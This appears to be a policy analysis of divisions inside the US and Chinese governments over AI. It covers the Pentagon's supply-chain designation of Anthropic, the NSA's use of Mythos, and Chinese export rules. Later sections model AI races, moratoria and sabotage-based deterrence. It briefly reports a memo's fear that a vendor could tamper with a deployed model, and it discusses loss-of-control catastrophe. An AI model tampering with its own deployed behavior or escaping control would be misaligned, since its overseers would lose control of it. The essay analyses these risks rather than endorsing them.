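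The formal finding came last. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei for three months, and on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation that day.

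Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under one of the laws. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

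From then on, civilian agencies could legally buy Claude while the Pentagon could legally keep removing it. This explains some of the apparent disunity later in the year. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, wasn't disobeying anyone when it ordered Claude in May and again in July.

### The model the agencies wanted

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials, and Anthropic described the talks as productive. News outlets reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy it.

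The NSA's use is the clearest exception to the ban. Officials told the Times that the agency was allowed to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, while the Pentagon didn't allow Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code. The NSA was using Mythos to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Its senior officials argued that finding and fixing the Pentagon's vulnerabilities would be far harder without Mythos, and an official who had recently left the government said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The sources were all anonymous, and those who had left may have held grudges, but the judge also noted reports of the NSA's use, and the government offered no evidence to explain it.

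Other agencies were less sure what they could do. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that in June the White House had still said nothing about Anthropic, while agencies were pressing for new tools. The Energy Department's chief of information technology later said that "everybody wants" Claude.

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month they received a new message telling them to "stand by". It said they didn't have to remove anything for now, but that the guidance could change again with the litigation. A Pentagon official told the Times that the reversal was temporary and that the order to purge Anthropic was absolute.

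The Air Force's deadline came from a memo of 5 March, in which the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The Air Force therefore seems to have sent the letter to carry out that earlier order on schedule. The reversal may have come from lawyers rather than from a change of view about Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

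Judge Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found Michael's main warning baseless. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to interfere with Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of Anthropic tampering with a future version.

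On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, appeared on stage with one of Anthropic's founders at a G20 meeting and told Bloomberg that the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk". A procurement lawyer quoted in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) said the statements were contradictory. They could both be true, since Lutnick was describing a relationship and Michael was probably describing the designation that the D.C. Circuit had left in force. But a supplier deciding whether to build Claude into a military product would have found it hard to act on both.

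The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. The table draws on a comparison in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Government-wide procurement law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
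| Danger it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The case depended largely on whether a supply chain risk has to involve bad intentions. The majority thought it didn't, and considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its motives. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in further use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was targeting saboteurs, and that a contractor who openly enforces its terms isn't one. Hegseth celebrated the decision with a post that began "Confirmed", ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation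 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the end of the year, one designation had been struck down, the other was in force and the appeal was unfinished.

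### Attempts at a single policy

The White House tried to give agencies a common direction, but it kept changing. In 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, cut regulation and encouraged exports. In May 2026 Trump abandoned a draft order that would have made companies submit their models for a safety review. David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, was among those who persuaded him that a 90-day review was too strict and would help Chinese competitors.

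Mythos then alarmed people inside the administration. By June the government had barred all foreign citizens from using it, including some of the engineers who developed it. Two weeks later the government lifted the ban without a public explanation.

In a memorandum that month, President Trump pushed the national security agencies to move faster on AI and told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). News of the memorandum came out on 8 June, two days before the report that agencies were still waiting for guidance on Mythos. Officials therefore had instructions to get closer to the leading companies but no clear answer about one of the most important of them.

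In August the administration told OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that it would review new models after all. The reviews would check whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Open models, including many Chinese ones, would be exempt. An executive whose company had been briefed said this made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous.

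The NSA helps with the government's testing of AI models, which is reasonable because few other agencies know as much about breaking into networks. But it also wants to use the best models against foreign networks, so it may be reluctant to report that one is too dangerous to release. A separate testing body would avoid this conflict of interest, though it would probably have less expertise.

The White House followed with an executive order and an industry accord in September, and in October it put the intelligence chief in charge of its AI policy. One person responsible for all of it could settle disputes like the one over Mythos. But an AI coordinator who can't move budgets or overrule Hegseth would be in much the same position as George Tenet before the September 11 attacks.

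### How quickly the military can change models

Agencies can also fall short of a leader's wishes even when they don't disagree with them. In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described slow adoption of AI inside the military, though the pace can be uneven. Clearing Anthropic for secret work took 18 months, but an official told the Times that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Gemini was probably faster to adopt because Google already had its approvals and a platform to put the model on.

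Removing a model is also slow. In late August officials said that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude on classified networks had switched to other models, and that the military had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and suggests targets for air strikes. The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August, but it took until around the start of October because Claude was part of so many systems. These details come from a BBC story summarised in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report.

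Missing a deadline by some weeks is a minor failure for an organisation the size of the Pentagon, especially during a war with Iran, but it can mislead outsiders about American behaviour. A foreign analyst who found Claude in a military system in September might have concluded that Hegseth was bluffing or that his officers were defying him, when technicians had not yet finished removing it.

### Applying the four tests

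Officials within a single department had different goals. Hegseth's first choice was apparently a supplier that accepted all lawful uses, his second was to have no Anthropic products, and his third was to have them on Anthropic's terms. Senior NSA officials seem to have preferred having Mythos on Anthropic's terms to not having it. They differed as their jobs would suggest, since the contract affected Hegseth's authority and the ban affected the NSA's ability to do its work. Dividing the United States into "the Pentagon", "the White House" and so on would therefore not be enough to capture the disagreement.

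The evidence on shared information is less clear. Michael's memo rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, although others in his department had tested Claude models before deployment and vetted the company for a year and a half. The Pentagon's own regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael wrote the assessment himself, and said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office that job. Either his colleagues' knowledge never reached him or it did not affect his decision. Judge Lin leaned towards the second explanation because she thought the stated reasons were a pretext. If she was right, better communication between offices would not have changed the outcome.

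Agencies carried out decisions better than a sceptic about unified governments might expect. Within about a week, at least ten agencies had acted on a social media post that came with no instructions. The Air Force worked toward the Pentagon's deadline until someone told it to stop. Even the NSA appears to have had permission for what it did. Nobody has produced evidence of an agency secretly defying a valid order, although a public lawsuit probably wouldn't reveal secret defiance.

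The government did worst on binding commitments. The two-year agreement of July 2025 broke down in less than eight months over restrictions that the Pentagon had accepted from the start. Policy on chip exports to China was no steadier. In April 2025, the government stopped Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, from selling one of its last permitted AI chips there. Trump reversed this in July after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, on condition that the government received a share of the revenue. A threat is also a commitment, and Hegseth's "final" ban on doing business with Anthropic didn't hold either. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law had allowed him to impose it on contractors.

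### Rivalry, second thoughts or tactics

Rivalry between agencies is the most obvious explanation for these events, but it explains some better than others. It accounts well for contradictions that happened at about the same time, such as the NSA testing Mythos while its parent department purged Claude, or Lutnick and Michael contradicting each other a day apart. The Times also describes departments competing for larger roles. Rivalry explains the beginning less well, because in February and March the president and the secretary of defence wanted the same thing, and most of the government went along with them within days.

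A perfectly unified agent could also have changed its mind after Mythos appeared on 7 April, because Anthropic had until then been one of several good suppliers and now had a tool that the government badly wanted. This explanation fits the White House fairly well, since it ordered the ban in February, was talking to Amodei in April and seemed friendly by September. It doesn't fit the Pentagon's leaders. In May Michael told a reporter that Anthropic could do nothing to get back into favour "at the Department of War", and Hegseth was still celebrating in September. Michael's hopeful email is also hard to explain this way, because he sent it a month before Mythos appeared and two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party.

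That email looks much more like a bargaining tactic. Hegseth had set a deadline and combined two threats, and Michael offered to settle just as the punishment began. Judge Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. The government argued that the continued negotiations showed the dispute wasn't about speech. Lin saw "two separate courses of action" within the government, which could describe two officials who weren't coordinating or a well-coordinated pair playing different roles. Robert Kennedy made a similar move in 1962 when he warned about the generals.

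If Hegseth's only aim was to win the contract, he should have stopped when the tactic failed, but he kept going for months, with some harm to his own department. He might have been bargaining with other suppliers, though. Suppose punishing Anthropic does the Pentagon 5 units of harm, and makes each of three other companies 50 percentage points less likely to demand a restriction that would do it 4 units of harm. The punishment then prevents an expected 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6 units of harm, so it is worthwhile even if Anthropic never gives in. Judge Lin did find that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. Lin meant this as a criticism, but a calculating, unified actor might also behave this way. Letting the NSA keep Mythos would then reduce the harm the punishment did to the Pentagon, provided that the other suppliers didn't hear about it, but they soon did.

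Different explanations probably apply to different months. The ultimatum and the email look most like a bargaining tactic, perhaps with some anger behind it. After April the White House seems to have changed its mind while Hegseth and Michael didn't, and the disagreement lasted because nobody with the authority to end it did so. This would fit Krasner's picture of a president who can overrule an agency but isn't paying attention better than Allison's of constant bargaining. But the evidence for it is thin. Trump may have been content to let the Pentagon fight while others made peace, which would look the same from outside.

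Four sets of papers would help to tell the explanations apart. The table lists what each set would probably contain under each explanation.

| Papers | Rival agencies | A change of mind | A bargaining tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between Hegseth and Michael, 2–4 March | Michael negotiates without telling Hegseth | Hegseth regrets the designation and asks for a deal | They agree to punish first and settle afterwards |
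| Approval for the NSA to use Mythos | NSA officials win it over objections from Hegseth's staff | Hegseth or the White House relaxes the ban after 7 April | Hegseth approves an exception and asks for secrecy |
| Orders behind the Air Force's reversal | The Air Force or its contractors resist the purge | Hegseth's office loses interest in the purge | Hegseth's office holds the threat in reserve during talks |
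| White House clearance of the September statements | Nobody cleared both | Michael was working from old guidance | The White House approved both |

The Air Force papers might not fit any of the columns. If they show only that lawyers were worried about a court order, the reversal is weak evidence of what anyone wanted.

The court file doesn't settle these questions, because most of it concerns the designation itself. Lin called the government's record of its reasons slim, and it contains no sign that officials considered milder measures. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting White House papers five years after a president leaves office, but the president can keep some categories closed for up to twelve. For an administration that ends in January 2029, requests can begin in 2034, though some of the most useful papers could stay closed until 2041 and classified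 ones even longer.

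## How unified China's AI programme is

Researchers who study Chinese AI policy work from published rules, the lists of agencies that signed them, what companies did afterwards, and conversations with unnamed sources. They also draw on an almost forty-year-old argument about how far the top of the Chinese state controls the rest of it. They have no record comparable to the court file in Anthropic's case.

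### Bargaining beneath one party

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied energy decisions, including the Three Gorges Dam. A Chinese ministry has the same rank as a province, so neither can give the other orders. Large projects needed the consent of many such bodies, any of which could stall them, and disputes they couldn't settle went to the leadership. Lieberthal called this system fragmented authoritarianism, in which a single party rules but ministries, provinces and the military bargain over policy beneath it. Andrew Mertha added in 2009 that outsiders could join this bargaining. In his studies of dams, journalists, campaigners and officials from other agencies delayed or changed projects that powerful bodies wanted.

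The opposing view is that Xi Jinping has centralised control since he came to power in 2012. He created or upgraded Party commissions that sit above the ministries, and chaired many of them. In 2023, as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Party revived a commission for science and technology and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its administrative office. An official who obstructs one of these commissions also risks a Party corruption investigation.

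China's early AI rules look more like the older picture. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study traced the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. Xi was not a key player. The Party itself was worried about losing control of what people read online, but the people who turned that worry into rules were much like those Mertha had met in the dam disputes.

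An earlier paper in the series, Carnegie Endowment (2023), counts the draft rules on generative AI among China's three most important AI regulations. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published the draft in its own name in April 2023. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, which seven agencies signed in July, asked companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Other agencies may have bargained the regulator down. But Sheehan reports that ChatGPT had alarmed the top leaders, who decided that the balance had tipped too far towards control. They may simply have told the regulator to relax the rules.

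### Who does what

The table takes its map of the agencies from Sheehan and its account of their political bosses from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

| Body | Main role in AI | Senior leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding rules; requires tests before public release | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy; plans computing infrastructure and the spread of AI through the economy | Ding Xuexiang formally, with He Lifeng influential through former colleagues |
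| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and technical standards | Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Long-term strategy and research funding | Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls | He Lifeng |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses, with its own teams that scout for commercial breakthroughs | Xi, through the Central Military Commission |

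The Ministry of State Security also helps to test AI for cyber vulnerabilities, and it hires private contractors for some of its hacking.

Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design". Since the Party Congress of 2022, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. If that is right, the two accounts of China are compatible, because a strong leader can preside over divided agencies, and may even prefer them divided. The system also resembles the siloed type in Jost's classification. If the army told Xi that an American laboratory was six months from superintelligence, and the science ministry thought this was nonsense, perhaps only Xi and his staff would see both assessments.

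The NDRC is supposed to reduce this problem. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership told it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this. Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or whether it works well.

Outsiders did learn of one dispute. In 2024 several governments were forming a network of AI safety institutes, and China needed its own institute to have any chance of an invitation. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result, in February 2025, was an association of existing institutions. The association doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. It leaves every member in place, which is the sort of compromise one would expect under Allison's governmental politics model. But Sheehan heard the story second-hand, and he describes parts of his account as informed speculation.

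Provinces and companies have some freedom to act on their own. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that local governments carry out and experiment with AI policy, while technology companies act almost as joint regulators. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that laboratories spend far more effort fighting one another than working together for the state, and that DeepSeek's advances surprised Beijing as much as Washington when they became famous in January 2025. The term "managed pluralism", from Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026), seems about right.

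The Chinese state does manage its AI industry, and three of the country's largest companies faithfully carried out its rules on chatbots that imitate human companions. The Cyberspace Administration issued the rules in April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off users' custom AI characters by that date, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories.

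### An export rule from draft to registration

China's proposed controls on AI exports are worth following closely because so many agencies have a stake in them. The background is the case of Manus, which the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) recounts. Manus is a start-up that became famous in 2025 for an AI agent and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 an office of the NDRC banned the purchase, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

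The NDRC, not the Ministry of Commerce, made the key decision. Asia Society describes this as a pattern in sensitive cases, where the ministry may start the process and a higher-ranking body may step in. The ministries took about four months to get a company that had already left China to comply.

The Ministry of Commerce then worked on a general rule. By July it was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Zhipu about limits on transferring models abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). On 21 August the Cyberspace Administration published a plan to help Chinese digital companies, including AI firms, compete abroad. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

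China's draft rules would ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of high-performing agents built for uses such as defence. They would restrict, rather than ban, exports of a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten best in the world. The commerce ministry said the controls would help to ensure "that AI remains under human control" (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

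The rules have large exceptions. According to the ministry's explanation, published by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), they do not cover technology that is already public. Foreigners can still use restricted models through an app, a website or a programming interface. A company gets a licence more or less automatically if it wants to release a restricted model openly or run it in its own data centre abroad. By 荣's count, three leading models exceed two trillion parameters. Two of these, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, have open versions that the controls do not cover, so the controls restrict only the third, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

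A single official who cared about both security and market share could have written this text, so it doesn't show that the security side and the companies struck a bargain. The sec­urity side got a register of the best models and the power to say no later, while the companies kept their foreign users. Trivium China listed model competitiveness and security risk among the priorities that Beijing was trying to balance, but every government has to balance those, however united it is. The August plan could have come from another agency with the opposite aim, but it was not simply a push for exports, because it also included pointed language about companies that behave badly abroad.

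The signatures on the new draft are weak evidence too. The same two ministries issued the previous version of the list, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) records, so their signing again follows established procedure. The NDRC's absence is not much of a guide to its views.

Implementation began before the rule was final. Companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The last revision took 194 days from draft to publication, going by the dates in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At that pace, the final list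 would appear in late April 2027.

Other AI policies have moved more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, has been working on a general AI law since 2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature included the subject in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but that no official draft had appeared. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up the work, and Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, noted that the country still had no national AI law. Rules on ethics reviews for AI research were completed, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Draft AI Technology Ethics Rules for Public Comment* lists eleven bodies that drafted them. Ten bodies issued the final version in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

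The contrast between Manus and the AI law fits the idea that agencies matter less when leaders focus on an issue. Leaders may also see no urgent need for a law, because narrow rules are easier to change.

### Idle data centres and guarded data

Local governments have been harder to coordinate than companies. After ChatGPT appeared, they and their investors announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025. At least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Chinese news outlets claimed that as much as 80% of the new computing power was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity, and that more than 100 projects had been cancelled in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

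That month Xi himself questioned whether every province had to develop the same industries, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Beijing had told the provinces for years that AI was a priority, so they had not exactly disobeyed him. A local official who built a data centre could present it as an achievement whether or not anybody used it. This is mainly a failure of common goals, because the centre wanted useful computing power and the localities wanted investment.

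Threat models often estimate what China could do by adding up its AI chips, but the total is misleading because local computing centres leave many of their chips idle. If a country owns a million chips, and local centres hold 40% of them but use only a quarter of their share, 300,000 chips sit idle. A national project could not easily collect these chips, because they are spread over many small sites and come from different manufacturers. Reuters reported that the government was planning a network to pool and sell the surplus, with common standards by 2028.

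Chinese officials also complain about "data islands", meaning information that one agency holds and others can't get. During the 2020 epidemic, for example, cities and provinces built separate health-code apps and often didn't accept one another's codes. The State Council ordered agencies to share data in 2016. In 2025 it issued a stricter regulation, in force from 1 August, with deadlines for answering requests. The need for a second order suggests that the first did not work very well. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much agencies still withhold.

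In 2023 the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to build a market in data. It took over some of the Cyberspace Administration's powers, and its first director came from that agency, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. The new administration has also tried to open up data that companies hold, but early attempts to inventory that data reportedly met resistance, according to Asia Society. The same companies that switched off a popular feature on time have much stronger reasons to protect their data, and they can evade a vague demand for an inventory more easily than an order with a fixed date.

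### The army

The People's Liberation Army has gone through more upheaval than any other body in the table. On 31 December 2015 Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which put the military's space, cyber and electronic warfare units under one command. On 19 April 2024 he abolished it and set up separate forces for space, cyber operations and information networks, all directly under the Central Military Commission. This gave Xi and the commission more direct control over each force, but it removed the headquarters that was supposed to coordinate them. Outsiders generally took the breakup as a sign that the merger had disappointed him.

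The purges went further in October 2025, when the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the seven men on the commission in late 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who ran its anti-corruption arm, remained. In March 2026 the name of Liu Guozhi, who had led the commission's science and technology body from 2016 to 2021, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members.

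Xi was able to remove almost his entire high command, so he is certainly in control in one sense. But he presumably removed them because he thought they had been stealing, disobeying or building their own power, so the purges are also evidence that they had not been carrying out his orders faithfully in the years before. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, Xi may not have known what his own forces could do.

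Purges may not give Xi better information. A Chinese officer in 2026 has at least as much reason as Khrushchev's officers had to keep quiet about bad news, such as a military AI system that doesn't work. The lower levels seem to have kept working despite the purges. Asia Society finds signs of this in public records on the army's local teams, which look for useful commercial technology in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an.

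### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in a 2025 article for The Wire China that China's AI programme is not unified. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence was imminent, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. Official plans focused on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and there was no sign of a large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

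Graylin also reports that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them, and by spring 2026 apparently none had been sold. Beijing had also been pushing some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. A government that thought it was in a desperate race would be unlikely to slow its own companies, but one preparing for a long contest might do so if it thought dependence on American chips was the greater danger. The chip policy is therefore stronger evidence that Beijing is not rushing than that it lacks ambition.

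There is also some evidence that the programme is unified. In January 2025 the state launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). In April Xi told the Politburo to develop AI through the "new whole-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating the country's resources on a strategic technology. In September Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba already planned to spend 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years. Graylin rejects the picture of China as a monolith but accepts that the state can direct these companies when it sees critical interests at stake.

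China can also run a secret national project. In December 2025 Reuters described a programme, then about six years old, to build the machines that print the most advanced chips. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, engineers worked under false names, and people involved compared the programme to the Manhattan Project. So even if nobody has seen a superintelligence project, that doesn't prove there isn't one. But the secret programme Reuters described was in chipmaking, where China was years behind and knew exactly what it wanted to copy.

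Publication is a more useful clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. China's best laboratories were still releasing models for anyone to download in 2026, and the October draft makes such releases easy. A government that had gathered its best researchers into one secret effort would probably want to stop them.

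On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build extremely capable AI, with plenty of state support and some interference, but they are not part of a single project. This could change quickly. The export rule requires companies to report their most advanced models, so Beijing would know which companies to approach first if it decided to unify their work.

### How much silence is worth

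Most of the American disputes became public because someone sued, leaked information or posted online. A Chinese company can sue a government agency, but the country's administrative litigation law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and a newspaper that published the commerce ministry's disputes would not be allowed to do so again. No public document shows who asked for the open-source exception in the export draft, or who opposed it.

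Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that agencies fought over a policy, then hears no reports of a fight. If 80% of such fights in Washington become public, the silence lowers that chance to about 17%. If 10% become public in Beijing, the silence lowers it only to about 47%. The 80% and 10% figures are guesses, but the gap between the countries is surely large. The United States would therefore look more divided even if the two governments quarrelled equally often. Jervis also described a tendency to see rivals as more centralised than they are, which would add to this impression.

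Researchers can also overestimate how divided China is. Officials who lost an argument have more reason to talk to a foreign researcher than those who won it, so interviews may exaggerate the infighting. Outsiders can also see factions that aren't there, as Americans did over Khrushchev's second letter. The firmest evidence about China comes from things that are hard to hide, such as empty data centres, missing generals and a $2 billion sale that didn't happen. Such evidence is better for judging whether orders worked than for working out who argued for them.

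## Effects of internal division on races, deterrence and treaties

### A race with one divided player

In the moratorium game by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk, and because the pause is temporary, a state that pauses may still win later.

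In this example, two states are equally capable, W is 1, and a loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give each state these expected payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by matching the other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Below that range, racing is better whatever the rival does, and above it, pausing is better. When one state is well ahead, the game can also end in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

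Suppose instead that one of the states is a coalition in which the army puts C at 1, the leader's office at 2 and the science ministry at 10. The army would race and the science ministry would pause whatever the rival did, while the leader's office would copy the rival. The country races if the army can start a project without asking anyone, but pauses if all three must consent. A foreign analyst who worked out the country's average fear of losing control would learn very little about whether it will race or pause.

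Even members who fear catastrophe equally can gain different amounts from racing. In the table, racing against a rival that pauses lowers a state's payoff by only 0.05. The agency that would run the project also gets a budget, staff and prestige, and it will want to race if it values these at more than 0.05.

The rival has to guess which faction will win the argument. With C at 2, its best choice is to pause if it thinks the chance of the coalition racing is below 21%. With C at 3, that threshold rises to 52%. Doubts about another country's factions are therefore most likely to prevent a pause when both sides are only moderately frightened of the technology, as the United States and China perhaps are now.

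Division also slows programmes down, as it did the Soviet Moon rocket. In this game, whether a slowdown makes the race safer depends on which side slows down. Suppose C is 2 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. The frontrunner then pauses while the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If feuding cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning to 73%, pausing becomes too risky for it, so both sides race and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. The same amount of feuding in the laggard's government would have the opposite effect, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 6%.

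These numbers probably make delay look worse than it is. The game fixes the danger of racing at 15%, but a few extra years might let researchers reduce it. Roussel and colleagues also expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain. An agency that hides its progress from its own leader adds to that uncertainty, so even secrecy inside a government might help a moratorium a little.

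Threat inflation is more worrying. If the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is racing, they pause. But an agency that wants the project can report a 30% chance, which is over the 21% limit, and the leader then races for reasons that seem sound.

In the late 1950s, Air Force intelligence, whose service operated America's long-range missiles, gave higher estimates of the future Soviet missile force than the Army and Navy did. In September 1961, after seeing satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies jointly cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Army and Navy weren't neutral either, since they had their own budgets to defend, but a president who read all three services' estimates had some warning that the Air Force's figure was doubtful.

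Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that something similar is happening with AI. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying the paper describes comes from technology companies, which also know more about AI than the officials they lobby. The paper doesn't document a case of an agency inflating Chinese AI progress to win money, though it would be surprising if no agency were tempted.

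### Deterrence in five steps

Under MAIM, a state has to detect a rival's dangerous project, judge it correctly, make a threat that the rival believes, and be able to carry out the sabotage. The rival then has to stop. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 33% of the time. This estimate is crude, since a state can try again, but it shows why weaknesses at individual steps matter.

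Critics have concentrated on detection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why the two countries will struggle to see each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these reveal little about better algorithms. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. The work is spread over many laboratories. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal it, so monitoring can raise tensions. Arnold fears that one country might interpret the other's purchase of chips for a national cloud service as a dash for superintelligence, or miss a new model architecture altogether.

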